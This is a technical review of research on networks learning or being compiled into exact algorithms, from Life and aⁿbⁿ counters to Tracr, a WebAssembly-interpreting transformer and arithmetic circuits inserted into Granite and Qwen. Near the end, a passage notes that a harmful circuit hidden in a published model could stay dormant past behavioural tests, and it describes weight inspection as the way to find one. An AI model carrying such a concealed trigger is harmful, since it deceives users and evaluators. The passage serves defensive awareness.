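Gradient descent can find an exact logic circuit for Life. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) used a network of logic gates with fixed wiring and trained it to select one of 16 operations for each gate. During training, smooth formulas replace the operations, such as ab for "a AND b", so that gradients exist. Afterwards, each gate keeps only its most probable operation. Trained on all 512 patterns, the network learned the rule perfectly. Only 336 of its 3,199 gates did more than pass on an input, but this is still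 a large circuit for such a simple rule.

The one-step failures therefore came from a particular combination of gradient descent, a minimal ReLU network and unfavourable training settings, not from gradient descent alone or from learning from data.

### Training without gradients

Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, replace gradient descent with a different algorithm. They have not applied it to Life, but they use it to recover other small logical rules from examples.

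Every unit in their networks outputs +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. With m inputs, the squared weights must add up to m, and the weighted sum must never be closer to zero than a set margin, usually √(m/3). For 33 inputs, the margin is about 3.3. Three equal weights of 3.3 satisfy it, because the weighted sum is always at least 3.3 in size, but five equal weights of 2.6 do not, because the weighted sum can be as small as 2.6. If the data include every combination of a unit's relevant inputs, the margin limits the unit to depending on one input or three. The unit either copies one input, possibly with its sign flipped, or takes a majority vote of three. If one of the three inputs is constant, the vote becomes AND or OR.

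Training gives each example its own copy of the network, including the weights, and looks for values that satisfy two sets of constraints:

- A: every unit in every copy obeys its threshold rule with the required margin.
- B: connected units agree on the values passing between them, and all copies have the same weights.

Let z be the list of all these values, and let P_A(z) and P_B(z) be the nearest lists that satisfy A and B. Each step replaces z with

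z + β[P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z)],

where β is a step size, often 0.2. If the term in square brackets is zero, P_A(z) satisfies both sets of constraints and training is finished. Where the two sets come close without meeting, the term is not zero, so z keeps moving and can leave the area. Gradient descent, by contrast, can stop at a local minimum. There is no proof that the algorithm always finds a solution.

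The algorithm found a circuit of nine gates from the 16 rows of the multiplication table for two-bit numbers. An exhaustive search showed that the smallest possible circuit of AND and OR gates has eight. The network had two hidden layers of four units, and training found no solution when either layer had only three.

A harder test used random five-layer circuits that turn one 32-bit string into another. With 256 of the more than four billion possible inputs as examples, accuracy on new strings approached 100%. For comparison, Elser and Lal trained ReLU networks for a million steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam. On circuits of majority gates, these networks fitted all 256 examples but predicted only about 74% of the output bits correctly on new strings. The best of four alternative gradient-trained designs reached 85% with 512 examples.

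This comparison changes more than the training algorithm, because the margin also supplies the information that the answer consists of simple gates. Elser and Lal tried to give gradient descent similar information on Rule 30, a one-dimensional relative of Life in which a cell's new state is "left XOR (centre OR right)". When they forced each unit to keep only three nonzero weights after every AdamW step, the networks could not fit the training data. A penalty that favoured sparse weights without forcing them worked much better. With it, gradient descent also learned the rule, reaching perfect accuracy on new inputs after training on 160 examples from a row of 16 cells. For two steps of Rule 30, gradient descent with the same penalty struggled to fit the training data, while the constraint method did better.

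Most of the gradient-descent comparisons used a single random initialisation and a fixed number of steps, so better settings might narrow the gap. Initialisation seemed to matter little for the constraint method. On one random circuit, three runs from different starting values took almost the same number of steps, though they ended with completely different weights.

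## Counting: a perfect network that training moves away from

Training on the Game of Life often gets stuck at a higher loss than a perfect network would have, but on a simple counting task it can reach a lower loss than a perfect network and still produce a network that makes mistakes. The task is to recognise strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. Parity takes one bit of memory, but here the network must remember how many a's it has read, and that number has no upper limit.

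### A counter in an LSTM

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a separate list of memory values. At each step it updates each memory value c by the rule

new c = f × (old c) + i × g.

The gates f and i are sigmoid outputs, so they lie between 0 and 1, and g is a tanh output, so it lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the current symbol and the network's previous output.

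Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed how to turn this rule into a counter. Both gates stay at 1, and g is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. On the string aaabbb, the memory value changes as follows:

| Symbol read | (start) | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

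The string has equal numbers of a's and b's when the counter c returns to 0. To reject strings such as abab, the network also has to treat any a that follows a b as an error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the counter is exact up to about 16.8 million. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar kind of network, cannot count this way because its update rule keeps every memory value between −1 and 1.

A sigmoid gets close to 1 for large inputs but reaches it only by rounding. If f were 0.999, only 37% of a count would be left after 1,000 steps. An exact counter therefore needs weights large enough to saturate the gates, so that their values round to exactly 0 or 1.

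Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, wrote down all the weights of such an LSTM, using 127 to saturate the gates. It has three memory values. Two of them stay at 1, and the third is the number of a's minus the number of b's. After each symbol, the network gives a probability for every possible next symbol, including an end marker. The strings come from a random process that adds another a with probability 0.7, so the correct predictions are:

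- after an a: another a with probability 0.7, or a b with probability 0.3
- after a b, if the counter is above 0: another b
- after a b, if the counter is 0: the end marker

The hand-built network makes these predictions, almost exactly, for every n.

### What training finds

Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size to predict the next symbol. They tried 3,360 combinations of settings, varying the amount of data, the initialisation, the regularisation and the stopping rule. The best network was trained on 950 random strings with n up to 21. They used another 50 strings, with n from 22 to 71, to decide when to stop training and which network to keep.

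When tested on every n up to 1,500, the trained network was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Once the first b has appeared, every later symbol is determined, and the trained network predicted 77.3% of these symbols correctly, compared with 100% for the hand-built network. One of the trained network's memory values acted as an inexact counter.

Weiss and colleagues had seen similar drift in an LSTM trained on strings with n up to 100. It worked up to n = 256 and then began to require an extra b. They explain that the gates were not fully saturated, so a network might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. After 50 of each, the counter would be off by 0.5.

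El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained ten LSTMs on strings of balanced brackets, which require the same kind of counter. The training strings had at most 50 symbols. All ten networks were almost perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols, but none handled a single string of 1,000 symbols correctly. The first error came after 917 symbols on average. Few of the networks had any saturated gates.

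Simpler networks have similar trouble. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) shows that a single linear unit counts brackets exactly if and only if it keeps all of its previous value and adds as much for an opening bracket as it subtracts for a closing one. It reports that trained units generally do not meet these two conditions. For transformers, *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) reports that gradient descent can train a single attention layer to count up to a fixed maximum, but has difficulty reaching the level of saturation this requires.

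### A lower loss than the perfect network

El-Naggar and colleagues found that LSTMs with a lower loss tended to count correctly for longer, which suggests an optimisation error that better training might fix. Lan and colleagues argue that the problem is the loss itself. Their perfect, hand-built network had an average loss of 0.358. A network trained without regularisation or early stopping reached 0.357, although it predicted only about 65% of the determined symbols correctly. Because gradient descent had already reached a lower loss than the perfect network's, a better optimiser would not have led back to that network.

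This can happen because a finite sample of random strings never matches the true probabilities exactly. For example, the longest training string had 21 a's. The correct probability of another a at that point is 0.7, but in the training data a b always follows the 21st a. A network that predicts this b with certainty has a lower training loss than the perfect network, which gives it a probability of only 0.3. In Nye and Saxe's parity experiment, by contrast, the input fully determined the correct answer, so the hand-written tree had the lowest possible loss. Training returned to it from nearby starting points.

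The trained network's probabilities are wrong because it overfits the training sample, but overfitting doesn't explain why its counter drifts. The drift persists because the loss barely depends on it. Only about one random string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's, so a counter that is accurate up to 21 does as well on the training data as an exact one.

Standard regularisation gives the perfect network a higher loss than the trained one. L1 regularisation adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and L2 adds λ times the sum of their squares. Lan and colleagues computed the loss for each network and for 2,600 variants of it, made by shifting the weights along two random directions. With L2 and λ = 0.1, the lowest loss around the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 around the trained one. The difference is this large partly because the hand-built network uses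 weights of 127, which are larger than necessary. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid already rounds to 1 at an input of about 17, but even with weights of 17 the loss would be about 800.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Lan and colleagues propose replacing these penalties with one based on *minimum description length* (MDL). The aim is to find the network H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to write down the training data D with the help of its predictions. A symbol that the network predicts with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. The second term is therefore the usual loss, and the first acts as regularisation.

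To measure |H|, they write each weight as a fraction. The code for a whole number has as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the number in binary. The weight 2/5 becomes

- 1 for the plus sign
- 11010 for 2
- 1110101 for 5

which makes 13 bits in total. The same code gives very different results from a penalty on size, as the following weights show. The last two are an example from Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*.

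| Weight | As a fraction | Bits | Square (L2 penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 | 16,129 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 | 0.0005 |

A small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits, as a single number below 1 holds a whole stack in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. L1 and L2 regularisation hardly penalise such a weight, but MDL does. Under MDL, memorising an accidental pattern in the training data improves the score only if it saves more bits than it adds. Predicting the b after the 21st a with certainty saves 1.7 bits for each string that long, while even the weight 1 takes 7 bits to write down.

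The hand-built LSTM scored about 3,920 bits and the trained one about 5,880, mainly because the trained weights take more bits to write down. No variant near the hand-built network scored better, but this is weak evidence that the network is a minimum, because moving in a random direction turns short fractions into long ones and was almost certain to worsen the score. The result for L1 and L2 is stronger, because a single better variant proves that a network is not a minimum.

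### Starting from perfect networks

Abudy and colleagues tested the penalties by searching for networks with a genetic algorithm. They used six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, balanced brackets of one kind, balanced brackets of two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and Toy English, a tiny fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, the starting population included a recurrent network that gave the correct probabilities.

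A genetic algorithm needs no gradient. It repeatedly picks two networks at random, copies the one with the better score, makes a random change to the copy and discards the other network. The changes could affect weights, connections, units and activation functions. If the perfect network has the best score, it should survive. For two of the languages, the search ended with these networks:

| Language | Penalty | Bits to describe network | Training data | Test set |
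|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | (perfect network) | 139 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | MDL | 139 | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| | L1 | 460 | −2.2% | +0.2% |
| | L2 | 600 | −1.1% | +11.4% |
| | none | 430 | −2.8% | +13.0% |
| Toy English | (perfect network) | 870 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | MDL | 414 | 0.0% | +2.0% |
| | L1 | 1,215 | −1.0% | +12.6% |
| | L2 | 1,330 | −1.3% | +21.0% |
| | none | 2,625 | −4.0% | +39.4% |

The test set contains every string up to a certain length, including ones that are also in the training data, and weights each by its true probability. The percentages compare each network's loss with the loss of the true probabilities. A negative training figure means that the network fits the training data better than the true probabilities do. With L1, L2 or no penalty, the search replaced the perfect network with a more complicated one that fitted the training data better and the test set worse. The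 pattern was the same for the other four languages. When Abudy and colleagues allowed changes only to the weights, the differences for aⁿbⁿ almost disappeared, but for Toy English the test loss was still 39% above the optimum with L2, compared with 0.8% with MDL.

MDL did not always preserve a perfect network either. The 414-bit network for Toy English gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur, which would make its loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, as they did for several other networks. For two kinds of brackets, the MDL search cut the network from 579 bits to 327, but encoding the training data took 9 more bits, and the result was 2% worse than the optimum on the test set. The smaller network has the better MDL score, but with about 29 times as much training data, the extra bits for the data would exceed the bits saved on the network.

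Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from perfect networks for three of the languages, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. The test loss rose in all nine runs, by between 0.1 and about 4 percentage points. The weights of the aⁿbⁿ network grew from 274 bits to more than 5,500. In five of the six runs with L1 or L2, the fit to the training data also got worse. The penalty, rather than memorisation, caused the damage in those runs by shrinking weights that the network needed. The researchers tested only one penalty strength.

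### Small networks that people can prove correct

An MDL search can also find a perfect network when it starts from random ones. Lan, Geyer and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm on 125,000 random networks for 25,000 generations in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). With 500 training strings, the search found a network for aⁿbⁿ with a single hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b.

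This network is simple enough to prove correct for every n. It gives each possible next symbol a score, treats negative scores as zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. The score of the end marker is always about 0.0000003. The other scores depend on the last symbol:

- After an a, the scores for a and b are 7/3 and 1, which become the correct probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.
- After a b, the score for a is negative. The score for b is 1 while the counter is above 0, so b has a probability of almost 1.
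- Once the counter reaches 0, the score for b is 0 too. Only the end marker has a positive score, so its probability is 1.

These cases and the first step, where an a is almost certain, cover every string in the language. The probabilities are therefore correct to within one part in a million for any n, which no finite test could establish. Lan, Geyer and colleagues gave similar proofs for other languages. For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks with 84 different settings, and none predicted all the determined symbols correctly on any of the counting languages.

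The search failed on strings with two kinds of brackets, which require a stack. It ended with a network that scored 148,497 bits, although Lan, Geyer and colleagues had built one by hand that scored 147,804. Because a lower score is better, the search's failure to find the hand-built network was an optimisation error.

Genetic algorithms also take a lot of computation. Each of Abudy and colleagues' searches ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days, while their gradient-descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer. The networks in these experiments are tiny, and nobody has shown that this kind of search works for large ones.

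### Description length with gradients

The length of a fraction jumps as its value changes, so |H| has no useful gradient. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) developed a smooth alternative for transformers. They replace each weight with a probability distribution and add a penalty that grows as it departs from a distribution shared by many weights. Weights that cluster around a few common values then have a short description. They proved that, in the limit of large networks, a penalty of this type can compress data about as well as the shortest possible program.

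They tested it on parity, using a transformer whose weights a compiler had produced from a short program. All the networks in the test fitted the training data perfectly:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe network | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | description length | 870 | 100% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Random | ordinary loss | – | 56.4% |

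The new objective strongly favours the compiled solution, but gradient descent still did not find it from random weights. In a smaller network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the shared distribution, which collapsed into a single peak during training when it should have had several narrow peaks, one for each common value.

Another approach, in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), doesn't require choosing a code for the weights. A network predicts each example before training on it, and the extra bits these early predictions require give an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained weights.

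Penalties on weight size may also work better than the LSTM experiments suggest. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed number δ. These weights cannot store extra information in ever finer digits, and every nonzero weight adds a minimum amount to the penalty. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, then the smallest possible L1 penalty, divided by λδ, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. The same holds for L2 with δ² in place of δ. Minimising the size of the weights then amounts to looking for a short program. However, the theorem covers only the best possible weights, which training may not reach, and because it describes the limit of large K, it is of little use for functions as simple as aⁿbⁿ.

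Ordinary gradient descent can also learn exact procedures when the training data show every step. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used a squared-error loss to train small recurrent networks to read and write one symbol at a time on a grid. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, the networks correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. Papazov and colleagues also extracted discrete rules from the trained networks and proved them correct for numbers of any length.

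Two features of this setup remove the difficulties with aⁿbⁿ. The procedure fully determines each step, so the data contain no chance patterns to fit and a perfect network can have a loss of zero. The grid stores everything that grows with the length of the input, so the network needs only a fixed number of internal states and no counter that can drift. The method worked even with GRUs, which cannot hold an unlimited counter themselves.

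## Programs compiled into transformer weights

Lan and colleagues chose the weights of their counting network one by one, but a compiler can generate a network's weights from a program. Researchers have used compilers to test interpretability tools, to run C programs inside a transformer and to add exact arithmetic to existing language models.

### RASP

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. They called it RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A variable in RASP is either a sequence, with one value for each position of the input, or a selector, a table that marks pairs of positions. A program starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It builds new variables from these with the following operations:

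- An elementwise operation computes a value at each position from other values at the same position, as a feed-forward layer does.
- `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The result is a selector, which corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it, as an attention head does.

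Reversing a word takes two lines:

- `flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)`
- `reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

For the input "hey", position 0 attends to index 2, position 1 to index 1 and position 2 to index 0, so the result is "yeh". The length n also has to be computed with attention. Averaging a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere gives 1/n, which a feed-forward layer can turn into n.

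In RASP, the number of times a loop repeats cannot depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program for a task is therefore evidence that a transformer can represent the task, and it gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads needed. Weiss and colleagues were the first to show that transformers can recognise correctly nested brackets with any number of bracket types, which they did with a short program.

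### One program through the Tracr compiler

RASP's own compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs and what their attention patterns are. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built one that also produces the weights. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")`
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`
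- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`

For the input "xacx", the program computes these values:

| Token | `is_x` | Values averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position, known as the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Tracr reserves separate entries for each sequence in the program. In this model the list has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, including a marker for the start of the sequence and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The four layers then work as follows:

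1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because the architecture always begins with attention.
2. The first feed-forward layer acts as a lookup table. It reads the token and writes 1 or 0 into the entry for `is_x`.
3. One head in the second attention layer gives a high score to the current position and all earlier ones. It averages their `is_x` entries and writes the result into the entry for `frac_prevs`.
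4. The second feed-forward layer does nothing.

To produce these weights, Tracr first converts the program into a graph and lists every value each sequence can contain. It then turns each operation into a ready-made attention or feed-forward block, assigns the blocks to layers and combines them into weight matrices. Listing the values requires a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the compiled model isn't guaranteed to be correct on longer inputs. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation and doesn't support conditions that combine several selections with "and" or "or". Lindner and colleagues could still compile solutions to all the tasks in the RASP paper after rewriting a few programs.

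Sorting a list of distinct numbers takes a longer sequence of the same parts. For each number, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer count how many others are smaller, which gives the number's position in the sorted list. A second attention layer then moves each number to its position.

### Training on the same tasks

A transformer trained on one of these tasks may or may not learn the programmed solution. Weiss and colleagues tested this on a task called double-histogram, in which the model must output, for each token, the number of different tokens that appear as often as it does. In "aaabbccdef", the answer for d is 3, because d, e and f each appear once. They trained a two-layer transformer with an additional loss that penalised differences between its attention patterns and those of the RASP program. The trained model was 99.9% accurate on new inputs, and its attention patterns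 closely resembled the program's.

This result shows that gradient descent can reach the programmed solution when the training data include its attention patterns. Weiss and colleagues write that without these patterns, training finds the RASP solution only "occasionally." According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity between the trained and programmed solutions in their experiments varied by task, and for reversal the attention patterns matched only partly. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduces a restricted version of the language, RASP-L, to help predict which tasks transformers will learn.

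Shaw and colleagues used their 2024 compiler, ALTA, to study the effect of intermediate steps. Its language allows loops, and it compiles programs to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. The compiled programs prove that such transformers can represent parity and addition for inputs of any length. Transformers trained only on inputs and answers can fail to learn these algorithms, so Shaw and colleagues also trained on traces, which record the state of the compiled program after every step. Traces break the problem into small pieces, as giving the output of every XOR gate does for parity. Success still depended on the training data and on how the model encoded positions.

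### A known right answer for interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network uses, but they usually have no way to check whether their explanation is right. With a compiled model they can check, because its algorithm is known in advance. For example, a tool is wrong if it reports that the first attention layer of the model above computes `is_x`.

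But a tool that passes this test may still fail on trained networks. In a compiled model, most weights are zero and each sequence in the program has its own entries. Trained networks often represent more features than they have entries by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Lindner and colleagues made their models more realistic by compressing them. They kept the compiled weights fixed and used gradient descent to learn a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer entries. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition.

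InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains transformers trained to imitate compiled ones. The training assigns each step of a known program to a particular part of the network and stops the other parts from affecting the output. Their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks, but the algorithm is still known. However, the researchers imposed that algorithm, and ordinary training might have produced a messier one that is harder to find. Success on InterpBench is therefore better evidence for an interpretability tool than success on raw Tracr models, but it doesn't guarantee that the tool works on a language model.

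Other researchers work in the opposite direction and turn trained transformers into readable programs.

### Transformers as general-purpose computers

A Tracr model runs one program for a fixed number of steps. A looped transformer removes the limit on steps by feeding its output back in as its next input. *Loom* describes a looped transformer with eight layers and calculated weights. Its state is a table of 155 × 1,024 numbers that holds both the program and its data, and each pass through the layers carries out one step. The idea goes back to the 2023 paper *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. In *Loom*'s design, every step takes the same amount of work, but the program and its data have to fit in the table.

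*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a different design, which the company Percepta announced in March 2026. The transformer generates text one token at a time in the usual way, but this text is a record of a running program. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which programmers can compile C. To add 3 and 5, the model reads instructions to store 3, store 5, add and output, then writes the result of each instruction in turn, using at most five tokens for each.

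The tiny network has seven layers and a residual stream of 36 numbers. Each layer has 18 attention heads that work with lists of two numbers. The network has about 64,000 weights, not counting those that encode the tokens and produce the output.

A program needs memory, but a transformer can't change what it has already written. The interpreter instead looks back for the value it needs. An entry stored under index j has the key (2j, −j²), and a search for index i uses the query (i, 1). The match score is

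2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. For i = 3, the entries 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The head returns only the value with the highest score, instead of the usual weighted average. If the program has stored several values under the same index, their scores tie, so finding the latest one requires some way to break the tie. Other heads keep running totals, such as the current position in the program, by averaging all past changes and multiplying by the number of steps.

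Two-number keys also make the search fast. An ordinary transformer compares each query with every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the record. When keys are points in a plane, the best match is the point furthest in a given direction, and finding it takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the record's length. For a record of five million tokens, that is roughly 20 steps instead of five million comparisons. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The system ran a compiled Sudoku solver that solved a famously difficult puzzle in under three minutes.

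The formula is exact, but computer arithmetic can introduce rounding errors. The best entry's score is only 1 higher than its neighbours' scores, while the scores grow as i². In a search for index 5,000 with 32-bit arithmetic, the scores for indices 4,999, 5,000 and 5,001 all round to 25,000,000, so the head cannot select the right entry. With 64-bit arithmetic, the scores stay exact up to an index of about 95 million. The claim that the transformer executes every correct program correctly therefore depends on a number format with enough digits for the indices in use.

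In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com), a software architect and an AI agent report rebuilding a small version of the system from its description. Their interpreter has 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights. On every test program, it produced exactly the same record as a conventional interpreter.

They also tried to train a transformer to do the same job. At first it produced a perfect record for none of the 50 test programs. Training on easier programs first raised this to 39. The attention layers had learned to fetch the right two numbers, but the feed-forward layers could not reliably add them. The architecture could represent the interpreter, so this was a failure of training. The result is weak evidence about training in general, because neither the architect nor the agent had a background in machine learning, and a different training setup might have worked.

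### Exact circuits inside a pretrained language model

Percepta's transformer runs programs but can't hold a conversation. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added calculated arithmetic circuits to two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products.

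The main difficulty is normalisation, which Tracr avoids by leaving it out. Before each layer, these models multiply the residual stream by a factor λ that depends on the token and can vary more than 250-fold. A circuit that expects the number 7 receives 7λ instead. Sah therefore stores a constant 1 next to the 7, which becomes λ, and has the circuit divide one by the other. The models' feed-forward layers have no division, but they do use the activation function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). If r is the rescaled constant and v the rescaled number, then

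v/r ≈ (12Δ/π²) × Σₖ SiLU(−e^(kΔ)r) × (−e^(kΔ)v),

where k runs over a range of whole numbers and Δ = 0.55. Each term is one unit, with a weight about 1.7 times larger than the last. Changing λ only shifts which units contribute most to the sum, so the total hardly changes.

To keep the circuits from interfering with the model, Sah widened the residual stream from 2,560 entries to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen. The original weights read only the original entries, and the circuits use the new ones. The new entries change the average that normalisation relies on, so Sah scaled down the original normalisation weights to compensate. Without this correction, Qwen's score on a science test fell from about 93% to 39%.

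The following results compare each original model with the version that contains a circuit:

| Measure | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| First whole number in the answer is correct | 15.7% → 97.1% | 47.3% → 99.5% |
| Same, with no stray decimals after it (circuit only) | 90.8% | 99.5% |
| Average score on five language and reasoning tests | 56.5% → 56.9% | 66.1% → 66.4% |
| Memory | 6.8 → 7.9 GiB | 7.9 → 10.7 GiB |
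| Time to read 2,048 tokens | 96 → 130 ms | 291 → 434 ms |

The arithmetic scores come from 1,200 problems. The circuit in Granite produced the right digits 99.2% of the time, and 100% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. The final answer could still be wrong, because the language model resumes generating after the circuit finishes, and Granite sometimes added a decimal point and more digits.

The circuits have 1.33 million nonzero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of each model. The memory and time figures in the table depend on a special program that skips the zeros. Storing the widened matrices in full, zeros included, makes each model about twice as large or larger.

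Sah also fine-tuned the same models on 12,800 arithmetic examples by training a small set of additional weights. Fine-tuning raised Granite's accuracy from 25% to 42%, while the circuit raised it to 97%. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy from 74% to 62%, while the circuit raised it to 99.7%. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, so a longer run or better data might narrow the gap.

Even an exact circuit can make the model around it less accurate. Granite normally reads numbers in chunks of up to three digits, but an early version of the circuit wrote one digit at a time, and Granite's accuracy on a sample of 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite got wrong only after the change, the circuit had calculated correctly, but Granite mishandled the unfamiliar format. Writing the answers in Granite's usual chunks fixed the problem.

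Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, combined training and compilation. They trained a small network to write children's stories one character at a time and then compiled it into the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Qwen's number format represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but not every larger one. They therefore restricted the small network during training to whole-number weights and to units that output 0 or 1. Two ReLU units can reproduce each of these exactly, because for whole numbers z and θ

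ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

is 1 if z is at least θ and 0 otherwise.

In tests of 300 characters, the compiled network wrote exactly the same text as the original. It uses one token of the larger model per character. An earlier project, QwenPU, compiled a general processor into Qwen and ran another story model on it as a program, which took about 25,000 tokens per character. However, the restrictions seem to make the compiled network worse at predicting text. It needed 1.145 bits to encode each character of new stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs. Compiling also turned a language model of less than 2 GB into a file of 18.1 GB.

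### Running ordinary code instead

A language model can already do exact arithmetic by writing a line of code and letting another program run it. In Sah's test, a Python program that intercepted the problems scored 100% with Granite, without any change to the model's weights. Ordinary code is also faster. At five tokens per instruction, Percepta's 30,000 tokens per second amount to 6,000 instructions per second, whereas an ordinary processor core runs billions.

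Tzamos replies that an external tool returns only an answer, while the transformer records every step. This argument is weak because a conventional interpreter can also record its steps, and few people would read a record of millions of tokens.

Sah points to settings where running arbitrary code is a security risk or where the system can only run neural networks. A built-in circuit can help there, although a calculator that accepts only arithmetic would also avoid most of the security risk. Sah acknowledges that the circuits also create a security problem. They stayed completely inactive on 11,134 inputs that were not meant to trigger them. A harmful circuit hidden in a published model could stay inactive in the same way, and ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would probably miss it. Finding it would require inspecting the weights, for example for unexpected dimensions or blocks that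 are almost entirely zero.

The people who rebuilt Percepta's system suggest that gradients could flow through a computation inside the network, so that training could adjust whatever comes before it. An ordinary tool call doesn't allow this. Neither do the exact lookups, because a head that returns only the best match gives the same result after any small change to the query, so the gradient is zero. As a future extension, Tzamos proposes a softer lookup that blends several entries, which would have useful gradients but would no longer be exact.

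Chawla and Dhiman do not claim that their approach is better than running the small model separately. They note that a separate model can also run on the same machine, may need fewer resources and is easier to update. For practical computing, compiled circuits therefore make sense only in a few special settings. Regardless of this comparison, they are useful for testing interpretability tools and for proving what transformers can represent.

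### Layers that store facts

Language models appear to store much of their factual knowledge in feed-forward layers. No short program can generate such facts, because nothing about the name "France" implies that its capital is Paris. But researchers can calculate weights for a layer that stores a given list of facts.

In these studies, a fact links a key, such as the list of numbers that represents "France", to a value, such as the list that represents "Paris". A layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger inner product with the correct value than with any other value. Picking one of V values takes log₂V bits, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, storing F facts takes at least on the order of F log V weights. Trained language models come close to this lower bound.

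The simplest construction adds up a contribution from each fact. For keys kⱼ of length 1 and values vⱼ, the output for an input x is

v₁(k₁·x) + v₂(k₂·x) + … + v_F(k_F·x).

If x is the first key, the first term is v₁ and the rest is interference from keys that point in similar directions. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reduce the interference by squaring the inner products, which turns a similarity of 0.1 into 0.01. A layer with m hidden units and random input weights can approximate these squares, and the formula then gives the output weights. For randomly spread keys and values of d numbers each, the correct value wins by at least

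1 − C√(F log F/(md)),

where C is a constant. This is positive once the number of weights, which is proportional to md, reaches the order of F log F. The construction therefore grows at the best possible rate.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, had earlier reached this rate for some sets of values with a different construction. They give each value a short code, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of values. A hidden layer with random gates maps each key to the right code, and constructing this layer only requires solving a system of linear equations, one per fact. A random matrix then expands the code into an output close enough to the right value.

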